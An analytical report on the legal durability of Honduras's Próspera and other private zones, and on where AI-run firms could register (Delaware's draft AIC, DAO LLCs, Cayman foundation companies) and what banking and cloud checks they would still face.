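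The owner would also need a real investment in Honduras. Tribunals often look for a contribution of money or work, some risk and a reasonable duration. A clinic with a building on Roatán would qualify easily. The developer's translation company has little there beyond a registry entry, so Honduras could argue that it is a Spanish business and not an investment in Honduras.

| Possible claimant | Could it claim? | Main difficulty |
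|---|---|---|
| American owner of a Próspera company | Possibly, under CAFTA-DR | Showing a real investment in Honduras |
| Spanish owner of a Próspera company | Possibly, under Spain's treaty | Showing a real investment in Honduras |
| Nominee owner with no real control | Doubtful | The nominee risked no money of their own |
| Ownerless Próspera company | Almost certainly not | It has no foreign owner |
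| The AI system itself | No | It has no nationality or legal personality |

A Próspera company usually couldn't claim in its own name, because investment treaties protect foreign investors. The company, if it legally exists, exists under Honduran law. CAFTA-DR lets an American who owns or controls a Honduran company claim on its behalf, but an ownerless company has nobody to do so.

Founders could try to avoid this by placing an American company above the Próspera one. Honduras Próspera Inc. is a Delaware company, and an AI could manage a Delaware company as well as a Próspera one. But CAFTA-DR lets a state refuse protection to an American company if it has no substantial business in the United States or another treaty country and people from outside those countries own or control it. That would probably exclude a Delaware shell belonging to the Spanish developer.

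The exclusion might not apply as written to a Delaware company with no owners, because nobody from outside the treaty countries would own it. A tribunal could still apply the exclusion by deciding that whoever set up the AI controls the company. The drafters almost certainly never considered such a company, and a tribunal would look for a reason to deny it the treaty's protection.

Timing would be a problem for nearly everyone who registers now. Tribunals generally reject claims from investors who restructure to gain treaty protection once a dispute has begun or is clearly coming. Someone who formed a company in 2026 would also find it hard to argue that they had a legitimate expectation of stability, because they knew, or could easily have found out, that the Supreme Court had voided the regime two years earlier.

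Cost would rule out most of the remaining claims. ICSID asked each side in Próspera's case for two $200,000 advances before the main phase began, and lawyers and experts cost far more. The translation company's owner would therefore spend at least $400,000 to recover $50,000 in assets. For a small AI-run firm, even a valid treaty claim would be worth very little.

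## How long do privately governed zones last?

Honduras has twice created a legal basis for privately governed zones. The first lasted less than two years, from January 2011 to October 2012. The second, the ZEDE law, lasted almost nine years, until its repeal in April 2022. The zones held 50-year concessions, according to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024), but Próspera was less than seven years old when the Supreme Court voided the law in 2024.

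Próspera still operates although the law that authorized it is no longer in force, so how long a zone lasts depends on what is being measured. Buildings can stand and tenants can pay rent long after a zone has lost the power to make rules. That might be enough for a landlord, but a company that exists only as an entry in the zone's registry also needs the zone's legal powers to last.

### Why a promise of autonomy is hard to keep

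A state that can grant autonomy can usually take it back. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government would gain from a binding promise, because investors would pay for it, but nobody can make the next government keep it.

*Creating the First Honduran ZEDE* recounts that in 2016 Próspera's founders, Brimen and his partners, spent six months checking the ZEDE programme, including whether the Honduran government was "credibly committed" to it. They could study the statute and question officials, but the zone's future depended on who won the 2021 election, which they could not have known in 2016.

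The American economist Raymond Vernon described the investor's side of the problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Before a mining company digs, it can go to another country, so the government offers it low taxes. Once the company has paid for shafts and a railway, it can't move them, so the government can demand better terms.

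Much of the money in a private city, as in a mine, goes into things that can't be moved, such as land, roads and pipes. The promoter can keep some bargaining power by holding back later phases. Just before the repeal vote in 2022, Próspera's backers said they planned to invest "hundreds of millions of dollars" and create tens of thousands of jobs, González reports in *Honduran economic zones in 'limbo' after government repeal* (Associated Press). Such a plan gives the promoter leverage only if the government believes it and cares about the jobs.

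Software companies in the registry have almost nothing tied up in the zone and can register elsewhere for a few hundred dollars. This protects the companies but does little for the zone, because Honduras loses almost nothing when they leave.

### A simple model of the government's choice

Suppose that a government decides each year whether to keep a zone. It keeps the zone if

B + (d × p × A) > G

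where:

- B is the benefit of keeping the zone for the year, including taxes, jobs and the goodwill of investors.
- A is the size of the award that the zone's promoter would claim.
- p is the chance that a tribunal grants the award and the promoter can collect it.
- d is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the government gives to a bill that arrives after it has left office.
- G is the political gain from abolishing the zone.

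The figures in this example are invented, and putting a dollar value on votes is crude. Let B be $5 million, G be $40 million and d be 0.2, so that ministers care a fifth as much about a successor's bill as about their own. For simplicity, assume the tribunal grants either the full claim or nothing. Larger claims are less likely to succeed, because they are harder to prove and a poor country is less likely to pay them.

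| Claim (A) | Chance of collecting it (p) | Expected award (p × A) | After the discount (× 0.2) | With the $5 million benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 60% | $60 million | $12 million | $17 million |
| $400 million | 40% | $160 million | $32 million | $37 million |
| $1.6 billion | 10% | $160 million | $32 million | $37 million |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $20 million | $25 million |

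No total reaches $40 million, so the government abolishes the zone in every row. The $10 billion claim deters the government less than the $400 million claim does, because it is 25 times as large but only one-fortieth as likely to be collected. Real tribunals can award part of a claim, so a huge claim would probably deter the government more than it does in the table.

The discount, d, matters more than the size of the claim. If the award came due while the same government was still in office, d would be 1, and it would keep the zone in every row.

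Honduras fits this fairly well. Castro's government left office in January 2026, and the tribunal hearing Próspera's claim still hasn't ruled on the merits, so a later government will have to pay any award. *Honduras Ends Its Experiment With Charter Cities* (Doherty, 2022) quotes an email in which Brimen argued that breaking the agreements "would make no logical sense" because the liabilities would be "staggering". That is a good argument for Honduras as a whole, but a much weaker one for ministers who expect to leave office before any payment is due.

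Castro gained a lot politically from the repeal. She had campaigned on abolishing the zones, and their best-known supporter, former president Juan Orlando Hernández, was extradited to the United States on drug charges in the same week as the repeal vote. Guillermo Peña, who ran the agricultural zone Orquídea, told Doherty that Hernández's reputation had done much of the damage to the zones. Even Hernández's party no longer wanted to defend them.

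The zones brought the rest of Honduras little tax revenue each year. In Morazán, a zone of rented homes near Choloma, officials refused to let the founder set income tax below 5%, according to the Charter Cities Institute's *Ciudad Morazán*. At 5%, a resident earning a hypothetical $6,000 a year would pay the zone $300, and the zone would owe 12% of that, or $36, to the rest of the country. Ten thousand such residents would produce $360,000 a year for the country. Jobs would have mattered more to voters, but most of the promised jobs didn't exist yet.

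### Why repeal is easier than closure

In the model, the government has only two choices, but Castro's government took a course between them. It repealed the law, called the repeal "historic" and left the zones open. Rodolfo Pastor, a cabinet member, told González that the government didn't want to destroy what investors had built and would set up a committee to talk to the three zones.

A repeal on paper that leaves the zone open can be attractive to a government. In the invented example, the claim is $400 million, and such a repeal brings $35 million of the $40 million political gain. The government also keeps the $5 million benefit because the zone stays open. The promoter has lost less, so the chance of an award halves, and the award's discounted cost falls from $32 million to $16 million.

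| Choice | Political gain | Discounted award | Lost benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the zone | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Repeal the law only | $35 million | $16 million | $0 | $19 million |
| Close the zone | $40 million | $32 million | $5 million | $3 million |

In April 2022, Jeffrey Mason of the Charter Cities Institute thought the zones' best hope might be a deal that gave them fairly long-term stability while the government took "a public victory lap", as Doherty reported. Castro's government neither made such a deal nor closed the zones.

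Honduras's Supreme Court doesn't fit the model. Its judges don't have to fund an arbitration award, and they can void a law that politicians would rather leave partly in force. An investor who considered only what Congress might do would not have anticipated the court's 2024 ruling.

Reputation is also hard to include in the model. *The Negative Impact of Prohibiting and Restricting Honduras’ Special Economic Zones*, an article from the Guatemalan university UFM, argues that the ruling harms foreign investment well beyond the zones. That is plausible, since a factory owner with an ordinary permit might also wonder what else a court could void retroactively. But the lost investment would be spread over many years and companies, so a government looking for votes would discount it much as it discounts an arbitration award.

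### What happened to Morazán and Orquídea

The national committee approved Morazán at the end of 2019. Its founder, Massimo Mazzone, is an Italian businessman who made his money in pharmacies and drug wholesaling. He took the idea from the American anthropologist Spencer MacCallum, who proposed "entrepreneurial communities" in which a single owner rents out all the property and pays for public services from the rent. Tenants have no elected council. Mazzone first considered building a district inside Próspera, but found it easy enough to start a separate zone, and copied many of Próspera's regulations word for word.

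Mazzone also chose a better location than most charter-city projects have. Choloma has more than 200,000 people and many factories, and Ciudad Morazán rents to the call-centre and factory workers who already live nearby. Morazán is planned for up to 10,000 residents on 24 hectares.

Ciudad Morazán planned for employers to come first, with their workers living next door. It says all the large companies that had intended to move in cancelled or paused their plans after the change of government, and it tries to present this as good news for families looking for homes. By October 2024 it had more than 20 companies, in fields such as real estate, energy and software (Ugorji 2024, in *Groups of People Hurt by Honduras Radical Supreme Court*). Impunity Observer's *IO Podcast* put the population at a few hundred.

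Morazán suffered this damage without being closed. Juan Carlos Barrientos, a constitutional lawyer, had predicted as much to González in 2022, saying that companies already in the zones would carry on but nobody new would risk money without a law. Doubt about a zone's future keeps employers away, and a zone without employers has few people who would miss it, so the next government can abolish it more easily.

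Besides politics, location may have kept the zones small. Mark Lutter, who founded the Charter Cities Institute and once worked with Brimen, told Bloomberg Law that a good legal system may not be enough to make people move to "the middle of nowhere". Morazán is a useful test of this explanation because it isn't remote. It still attracted some tenants after the repeal, but not the employers it was designed for.

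Orquídea was less ambitious and didn't try to house a population or write financial regulations. It opened in June 2021 on 1,000 hectares in southern Honduras and grew peppers and tomatoes in greenhouses, mainly for export. Peña told Doherty that it went only a few steps beyond the country's ordinary free zones, which have trade and tax benefits but little autonomy, and hoped this would help it survive.

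The repeal still hurt the business because it ended a rule that let Hondurans sell to the zone without charging sales tax. Peña expected this to cost about a million dollars. Catalyst's *Honduras' Charter City Experiment* describes a tour of the other zones and reports that Orquídea's website appeared to be defunct at the time. This is weak evidence of closure, since a farm can export peppers without a website, but it suggests that Orquídea had stopped presenting itself as a jurisdiction.

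### Projects that failed before anyone built them

A private city is easiest to stop before construction, when it has no residents to move and there is little to compensate. Honduras stopped the first of its special development regions, planned for the Caribbean coast around Trujillo, before it was built. PRI (2012) reported in July that politicians imagined something like Hong Kong on land where fishermen, farmers and Miskito people lived. The region would have had its own charter and some foreign oversight, protected by a constitutional amendment, but the Supreme Court voided the amendment that October.

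A similar dispute arose in Bhutan, where Art Finch, a South African-American entrepreneur, proposed a high-tech charter city at Gelephu, near the Indian border, in 2021. Officials at the highest levels of government heard his proposal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 2/3/25* (2025), a blog post on new cities, a video about the plan apparently spread on Facebook, people objected to giving Silicon Valley investors control of Bhutanese land, and the deal collapsed. The king then announced that Bhutan would build its own version, a special administrative region meant for a million people. Construction started in 2023.

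The objection in Bhutan was mostly about who would govern, since the government kept the site and much of the idea. But a state-run city still needs funding. Gelephu is projected to cost $100 billion, about 33 times Bhutan's yearly output. Saudi Arabia, which is far richer, has cut the first stage of its linear city at Neom from 170 kilometres to 2.4.

Praxis, a private venture that wants to found a new city, has received another $525 million from investors without having picked a site, Astral Codex Ten reported. In Vernon's terms, this is the strongest bargaining position it will ever have, because it can still negotiate with any government and has built nothing that one could seize. Destiny, the private city planned for Nevis, has less room to bargain because it is already tied to one island.

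### Two zones that have lasted

Dubai's government created the Dubai International Financial Centre in 2004. The United Arab Emirates amended its constitution and passed a federal law so that financial zones could replace federal civil and commercial law with their own, though federal criminal law still applies. The Centre has its own regulator and its own common-law courts, which work in English. Several thousand companies have registered there. Abu Dhabi opened a similar zone, Abu Dhabi Global Market, in 2015.

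The commitment problem is milder in these zones because the government owns the zone and benefits from its success. If Dubai broke its promises and the banks left, it would lose rent, fees and jobs. Dubai also has no elections that a party could win by promising to abolish the zone. It is therefore a poor guide to what state ownership would achieve in Honduras, where control of the zone would change hands with the presidency.

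State ownership doesn't prevent sudden changes either. In 2021 the ruler of Dubai abolished the arbitration centre that the zone ran with the London Court of International Arbitration, and moved its work to a centre elsewhere in Dubai. Companies that had named the old centre in their contracts had little warning that their disputes would go to one they hadn't chosen.

A privately run zone has lasted much longer in the Bahamas. In 1955 the colonial government signed a 99-year agreement with a company controlled by the American financier Wallace Groves, which promised to build a port on the island of Grand Bahama. In return, the company could license businesses to operate free of most taxes in the new town of Freeport, and had considerable control over who could come to work there.

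The first government elected by the Black majority took office in 1967 and objected that Freeport preferred foreign workers to Bahamians. In 1970 it took back control of immigration. The rest of the agreement survived that dispute and Bahamian independence in 1973. The company still licenses businesses there, but its disputes with the state have continued. In 2024 the government demanded $357 million from it for public services, and the two sides went to arbitration.

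Freeport is a good example of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, because the government demanded better terms once the town was built. It is also the best evidence that a private zone can last for generations. But the company didn't keep everything it had been promised. It also never had Próspera's power to write its own commercial law, so companies in Freeport register under Bahamian law.

### The Ciudad Blanca proposal

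Private promoters are still proposing new zones in Honduras. In July 2026, Indigenous leaders in La Mosquitia, in the east of the country, denounced one such project, Ciudad Blanca Tech Park. Its American promoter, New Land LLC, plans a "smart city" with a special investment regime and an autonomous business zone, according to Política Argentina, which drew on an investigation by the Honduran outlet Contra Corriente. The project's videos show skyscrapers, and its website offered residency linked to how much a person invested.

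The site would be at Brus Laguna, in a region that contains the Río Plátano Biosphere Reserve, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Miskito, Pech and Tawahka communities hold collective titles to large areas of the land. Rolando Eude, head of the Indigenous council Diunat, said the project was an attempt to develop the region and not a ZEDE. Other local leaders said the talks had been one-sided and nobody had properly informed the rest of the population. The promoters took down part of the website after the criticism began.

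Eude's denial is legally convenient, because Honduras no longer has a valid law for creating a ZEDE. Ciudad Blanca could perhaps become an ordinary free zone, but a free zone can't write its own company law or run its own courts. More autonomy than that would require another constitutional amendment.

The project would also start with less local support than Morazán had. People in Brus Laguna already have conflicts over illegal mining and land invasions, and their collective titles carry consultation rules. A promoter who reaches an agreement with one council while its neighbours object will probably face a lawsuit. Ciudad Blanca looks more like the Trujillo region or the private plan for Gelephu than like Próspera, which had a law and a plot of land before most Hondurans had heard of it.

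### Which protections have held?

| Zone | Who governs, or would have governed | Main protection | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Próspera, approved 2017 | A private promoter, through a council | Two-thirds rule, treaties and a stability agreement | Open, but the court voided its law |
| Morazán, approved 2019 | A single private landlord | The ZEDE law | Small; large employers stayed away |
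| Orquídea, opened 2021 | An agricultural business | The ZEDE law and modest aims | Lost a tax benefit; present status unclear |
| Trujillo region, 2011–2012 | A charter with foreign oversight | A constitutional amendment | Voided before construction |
| Private plan for Gelephu, from 2021 | A private venture | Support from senior officials | Collapsed; Bhutan is building its own version |
| Freeport, from 1955 | A private company | A 99-year agreement | Open, without control of immigration |
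| Dubai financial centre, from 2004 | The government of Dubai | State ownership | Open |

The Honduran constitutional protections performed worst. In 2021 Próspera's founders argued that repeal would be very hard because it would need two-thirds of "a highly partisan legislature". Less than a year later, Congress voted unanimously for repeal. A two-thirds rule protects a law against a narrow change of majority, but not against a scandal that turns both sides against it. Congress also gave reasons that any party could easily support, alleging in its decree (La Gaceta, 2022) that the ZEDE law harmed the national territory and usurped all three branches of government.

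The ordinary rule that a constitutional amendment needs a second vote protected the ZEDE articles better than the special rule did, because it kept them in force for two years after the repeal.

Treaties have protected the promoter's claim to money but not the zone's powers, though they may have helped keep Próspera open. Astral Codex Ten described Próspera's strategy in early 2025 as waiting for a friendlier government while suing for damages, and suggested that the lawsuit would give whoever won the election a reason to compromise. The conservatives won and have cooperated with Próspera, but their party created the zones, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit influenced them.

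Honduran zones have had little local support to protect them. Promoters avoided a local vote by building in thinly populated areas, but this left the zones with few voters to defend them later. Venessa Cárdenas, a leader in the village next to Próspera, celebrated the repeal with friends and family until almost two in the morning, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*. She would have accepted an ordinary business that paid tax and got permits "like everybody else". Groups near Orquídea had also opposed their zone, Radio América reported.

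Próspera has tried to show that it has supporters. After the 2024 ruling, Próspera ZEDE warned in *Honduran Supreme Court’s ZEDE Ruling Threatens Livelihoods of Thousands of Honduran Families* (2024) that the decision endangered thousands of jobs. Erick Brimen puts the zone's population at 2,399 residents in March 2026, but this probably includes many e-residents, as the zone's earlier counts did. A zone that grows mainly by registering foreigners online earns fees without gaining the local support that might save it.

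State ownership has the best record in the table, though Dubai's political system may explain much of it. Freeport lasted partly because it became a town with workers and businesses that the government had reason to keep, and partly because it gave up a power that voters resented. The two zones that lasted either belonged to the state or left company law to it, though seven cases are too few to establish a rule. Próspera appeals to AI-run firms because it is independent of national company law, but no private zone in the table has held that independence securely for even ten years.

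## Where else could AI-run firms register, and what would they still need from outside?

A founder who doubts that Próspera will last can register elsewhere. Wyoming, the Marshall Islands and the Cayman Islands already allow companies that software can largely run, and Delaware is considering a type of company designed for AI. Most of these places require at least one human or company on file, and banks want a human wherever the firm is registered.

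### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In July 2026 Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the legal AI firm Norm Ai, proposed a new kind of company called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*). Nay had argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. He and Patibanda-Sanchez want such firms to operate openly as AICs.

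The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would make an AI agent the manager of an AIC, whereas an ordinary LLC's manager must be a legal person. It defines the agent as software that pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft counts the AI as a person when it acts as manager and makes it the company's agent, so the objection that only persons can be agents would not apply.

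The draft also covers what an AI knows and intends, which courts often need to decide in fraud and negligence cases. The AI and the company are presumed to know any fact the AI holds or can derive from its training, and the AI is presumed to have intended any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The presumption of knowledge is very broad, because a large language model can derive much of published human knowledge from its training. For example, an AIC that sold a faulty translation of a safety manual would struggle to argue that it didn't know the correct pressure limit.

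Every AIC must have exactly one owner, its member. The member can be a human or a Delaware company, but not another AIC, so an AI couldn't build a chain of AICs. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, the AIC has no member and must wind up. An AIC therefore can't operate as a memberless company, though a founder could still try to make the Delaware company that owns it memberless.

The member must also name a human representative, who doesn't have to own anything. The representative's name and contact details go to the AIC's registered agent, which must be an established business with a staffed office in Delaware and more than 50 other clients.

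An AIC's manager might have less power than its promoters suggest. Under the draft bill, only the member, who owns the AIC, may sue to enforce the AIC's rights, so if a customer refused to pay, an AI manager would have to ask the owner to sue. Yet Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, and the bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits.

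### The supervised trial

At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials excuse selected firms from some rules. A committee with ten voting members would choose the firms. The voting members would include Delaware's Secretary of State, Attorney General and Chief Justice, and the Governor and Secretary of State would appoint six of the others. The committee would normally decide within 30 days, and rejected applicants couldn't appeal.

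Only Delaware companies can apply, so the Spanish developer from earlier sections would have to form an ordinary Delaware LLC, which would then own the AIC. The developer could ask to be exempted from particular state laws or licences, but the agency that enforces each one could refuse. Criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full, and an AIC couldn't be a bank.

Applicants must swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the AI agent, and describe how they would do it in an emergency. This is probably the draft's most useful safeguard, because it means someone other than the AI can shut it down. The Secretary of State can also suspend a test and order the AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to think the AIC is breaking the law or harming Delaware's interests.

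Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must tell them who owns it, that Delaware doesn't endorse it, when the test ends and where to complain. The customer has to bring any dispute to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC translate manuals for a manufacturer but not a birth certificate for a private person. This may be unintended, since the draft also provides for consumer complaints.

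Each test must end within 24 months, and the whole law expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also amend or repeal the law at any time, and existing AICs would have to accept the change. The law formally offers far less stability than Próspera promises, but nobody disputes Delaware's power to make it.

### Who would answer for an AIC?

Normally, only the AIC is liable for its debts. Its member loses this protection if they use the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or let it operate outside its stated purpose. The member must also keep the AIC adequately capitalised. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash.

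In the example of the faulty bottling manual, suppose the minimum is $100,000 (an invented figure). The translation company has $50,000 and no debts, so its member has to add slightly more than $50,000. The bottling plant then wins $2 million. If the company has the same $100,000 insurance policy as before, the plant could collect about $200,000, or 10% of its loss, compared with 7.5% from the ownerless Próspera company.

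The plant might also be able to collect from the member, which has to top up the AIC's capital whenever it falls short. A creditor can enforce that duty. After the judgment the AIC is short by at least $1.8 million, so on a literal reading the member owes the whole amount. If the member is a Delaware LLC with $300,000, the plant could recover $500,000 altogether, or 25%. But this reading would remove the protection that the draft expressly gives the member, and a judge might well reject it.

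The conflict between these clauses could explain why critics disagree about the draft. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the liability shield too generous. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Jenkins also reports that Ann Lipton, another law professor, doubts that the AIC would provide the intended protection at all.

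The draft doesn't require liability insurance, although a policy could pay victims without anyone having to decide whether the member owes them anything. Insurers would have to price a new kind of risk. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers the humans who run companies.

### Progress since the announcement

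Work on the sandbox began in July 2025, when a resolution gave Delaware's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law (Delaware News, 2025). The draft appeared five months late. Before then, the investor Mark Cuban had posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency, and Governor Matt Meyer had replied "On it!"

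On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents on safety assessments and on the industry's role in the plan. TechSpot reported that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting such state projects. The question about industry's role is fair, because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the AIC. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the plan was written by the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm building it.

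Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it needs approval from three-fifths of each house because it imposes a tax. Founders can't form an AIC until the trial opens, which would have to happen by December 2027 if the bill became law that June.

### Companies for decentralised organisations

Several registries already offer company forms that let software share in management. These forms were designed for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that pool money and vote through programs on a blockchain.

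In 2021, Wyoming became the first American state to let a DAO register as an LLC. A DAO LLC needs at least one member and a registered agent in the state, but either can be a company. Programs on a blockchain can help manage it as long as someone can change them. The LLC dissolves if it takes no action for a year. This rule is aimed at abandoned projects, and an AI trading every day would easily satisfy it.

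The Catawba Digital Economic Zone belongs to the Catawba Indian Nation in South Carolina. The zone exists mainly online, and like Próspera it offers its own civil law to companies elsewhere. Catawba officials hold four of the five seats on its governing authority. The management company holds the other, so it can't block a decision as Próspera's promoter can. CoinDesk's *US tribal nation linked digital economic zone publishes draft rules for DAOs* reported that the zone planned to accept DAOs as LLCs or as unincorporated non-profit associations, and the zone later adopted rules for them. The LLC rules closely follow Wyoming's, so a DAO registered as an LLC probably needs a member there too. An association has to be formed by people or companies, so it is a poor fit for a single AI.

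In the Marshall Islands, a DAO registers as an LLC and must state whether members or an algorithm manage it. A local firm called MIDAO oversees the registry, according to Blockworks' *The Marshall Islands Wants Money-making DAOs To Call It Home*. At least one person has to prove their identity, though they can live anywhere. The country's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (Amendment) Act, 2023* also covers non-profit DAOs, which nobody owns. It treats the people who hold votes and responsibility as the beneficial owners, even though they have no claim on the money. An AI-run firm would need a human willing to be treated as a beneficial owner on those terms.

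The newest of these laws is stricter about requiring a human. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *DAO Act* (2026), which received assent in March, provides for a "responsible person" for each registered DAO. If the responsible person is a company, it also needs a "designated natural person".

DAO laws are only a rough fit for AI-run firms. A program on a blockchain follows code that anyone can inspect, whereas an AI model usually runs on rented servers and may answer the same question differently the next day. The Bahamian definition covers only organisations that operate through programs on a public blockchain, so the translation company wouldn't qualify just because an AI ran it.

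### The Cayman foundation company

The Cayman Islands come closest to offering an ownerless company under settled law. A Cayman foundation company can exist without shareholders, and its founder can write its governing rules to suit its purpose. Jason Ta, a lawyer there, recommends this kind of company as a vehicle for AI. An AI can't hold property or make contracts by itself, so Ta suggests placing the AI inside an "AI-Driven Entity" that can (Ta 2025, in *Fintech 2025*).

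Even without an owner, a foundation company needs directors and a licensed local secretary, and once it has no members it also needs a supervisor to watch the directors. Companies can fill these posts, so a determined founder could put other AI-run companies in some of them. The secretary is the most difficult, because it is a regulated business that could lose its licence over a client it didn't understand, so it has good reason to ask who is in charge.

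| Form | Who must be behind it | Role for software | Can it lack an owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC (draft) | One member and a human representative | It must be the manager | No |
| Wyoming DAO company | At least one member, who can be a company | Shares management with members | No |
| Catawba DAO company | Probably as in Wyoming | Probably as in Wyoming | Probably not |
| Marshall Islands DAO company | At least one identified human | Can manage | Yes, if non-profit, but it has beneficial owners |
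| Bahamian DAO | A responsible person, with a named human behind any company | Runs through blockchain programs | Possibly, but not without that human |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors, a licensed secretary and a supervisor | Whatever its rules allow | Yes |
| Próspera LLC | A founder and a resident representative | Can do a manager's work | Unsettled |

### Why choose a contested zone?

Próspera's company law adds little for a human-owned firm. The Spanish developer can already form an ordinary LLC in Delaware or Wyoming and let an AI run the business as a tool, without any special statute. Foreign courts would also recognise an LLC from either state more readily than a Próspera company.

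A firm run by humans only on paper could also use an ordinary American LLC. It would have no reason to volunteer for Delaware's sandbox, where officials could inspect its records and would want to know who can switch off the AI.

Price and convenience are better reasons to choose Próspera. An e-resident company there costs at least $379 in its first year, while an AIC would owe Delaware $1,000 a year on top of an application fee and the compulsory capital. The agency sales page *Marshall Islands DAO LLC*, from ArxSetup, quotes $12,000 for the first year. Próspera also lets software file the application directly, which could matter to an AI agent forming 50 companies but matters little to a developer who needs only one and can fill in a form.

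Próspera's remaining attraction is its looser supervision. It doesn't require an online translation business to prove its capital or to tell customers that an AI runs it. A careful founder might still prefer Delaware, since meeting those conditions would also reassure customers. Próspera will tend to attract founders who are short of money, like its low taxes or would rather not answer the sandbox committee's questions.

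An ownerless firm has the most to gain from a permissive registry. If it could afford the fees, it would do better in the Cayman Islands, where a foundation company faces no 90-day rule and no dispute over whether its registry exists.

### What banks must ask

Any of these companies will probably want a bank account. The international standard for identifying who is behind an account comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations most countries have written into their laws. FATF defines a beneficial owner as the natural person, meaning a human, who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction takes place. A company or an AI therefore can't be the beneficial owner.

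A bank that takes on a company has to work through three questions in order, and moves to the next only if it can't find a satisfactory answer:

1. Which human has a controlling share of the ownership?
2. Which human controls the company in some other way?
3. Which human is its senior managing official?

| Firm | Controlling owner | Control by other means | Senior official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-owned Próspera LLC | The developer | Not needed | Not needed |
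| LLC with a nominee owner | The nominee, on paper | Perhaps the founder | The nominee, on paper |
| Delaware AIC | Whoever owns its member | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cayman foundation company without members | Nobody | Perhaps a founder or supervisor | A human director, if it has one |
| Ownerless Próspera LLC run by an AI | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Only the company in the last row has no person to name. FATF assumes in its third question that a company without a controlling owner still has a human running it, which was a safe assumption until recently.

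The third question also gives founders an easy way around the problem. An ownerless firm could pay someone to hold the title of chief executive and give the bank that person's name. If the AI still made every decision, the completed form would tell the bank very little. The bank might discover this if it interviewed the chief executive and found that they couldn't explain the business, but a less diligent bank would just copy their passport and open the account.

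The DAO companies show that legal recognition doesn't guarantee access to banking. ArxSetup says on its sales page that only cryptocurrency-friendly institutions tend to serve Marshall Islands DAO companies. NeoLegal, another agency, says founders commonly pair the Marshall Islands company with one in the United Arab Emirates, which handles the banking and employs the staff. Both agencies sell these structures, so they have a reason to make the second company sound necessary, but ArxSetup has no obvious reason to invent a defect in its own product.

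An AI-run firm could do the same, using a Próspera company for the business and a Spanish one for the account. The Spanish bank would then ask who the humans behind both companies are. The extra company gets the developer an account but doesn't help an ownerless firm, which has no human to name.

Cryptocurrency leaves a gap in these checks. FATF's rules cover exchanges and other businesses that hold coins for customers, but anyone can create a wallet on their own computer without identifying themselves. The translation company could take payment in a stablecoin and pay its suppliers from the same wallet. It would have to answer the three questions only when it needed ordinary money. But the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins in a particular wallet, so a firm that avoids banks may still depend on a company that is subject to court orders.

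### Trouble with Honduras's own offices

Próspera's promoter alleges in its treaty claim that Honduran offices withheld tax numbers from Próspera companies and refused some company filings. These specific allegations come from one side, but they are these companies' best-documented difficulties.

A business in Honduras generally needs a tax number to issue an official invoice or clear imported goods through customs. A clinic on Roatán without one could therefore have a valid certificate from Próspera and still be unable to get an imported scanner through customs in the ordinary way. A Honduran bank that asks for the number would also have a reason to refuse the clinic an account.

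An online firm with no Honduran customers can ignore most of this. But banks elsewhere also ask new corporate clients for a tax number and proof of registration, and a bank's compliance officer may look up Próspera and quickly find the 2024 ruling. The FATF standard doesn't forbid the bank from accepting a Próspera company with a known human owner, but the bank could still decide that one small account isn't worth the trouble.

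### Computing suppliers and customers

An AI-run firm depends on computing more directly than on banking. Without a bank account, the firm can't pay its next bills, but if the cloud company closes the firm's account, the AI itself stops running unless a copy exists somewhere else.

Whether the firm can move depends on the model it uses. Many firms would rent a model from an AI company over the internet and never hold a copy of it. The AI company can end the service if the firm breaks the terms, and the firm would then have to switch to a different model, which might run the business quite differently. A firm that uses a model with freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can keep its own copy and restart on any suitable server it can pay for.

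Computing suppliers generally face much lighter identity rules than banks. Most require a working payment method and acceptance of their terms, and some take cryptocurrency. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Under a rule like that, the ownerless translation company would fail the cloud company's identity check just as it would fail the bank's. It could try a supplier in another country, but a large AI system needs scarce chips that a limited number of companies rent out.

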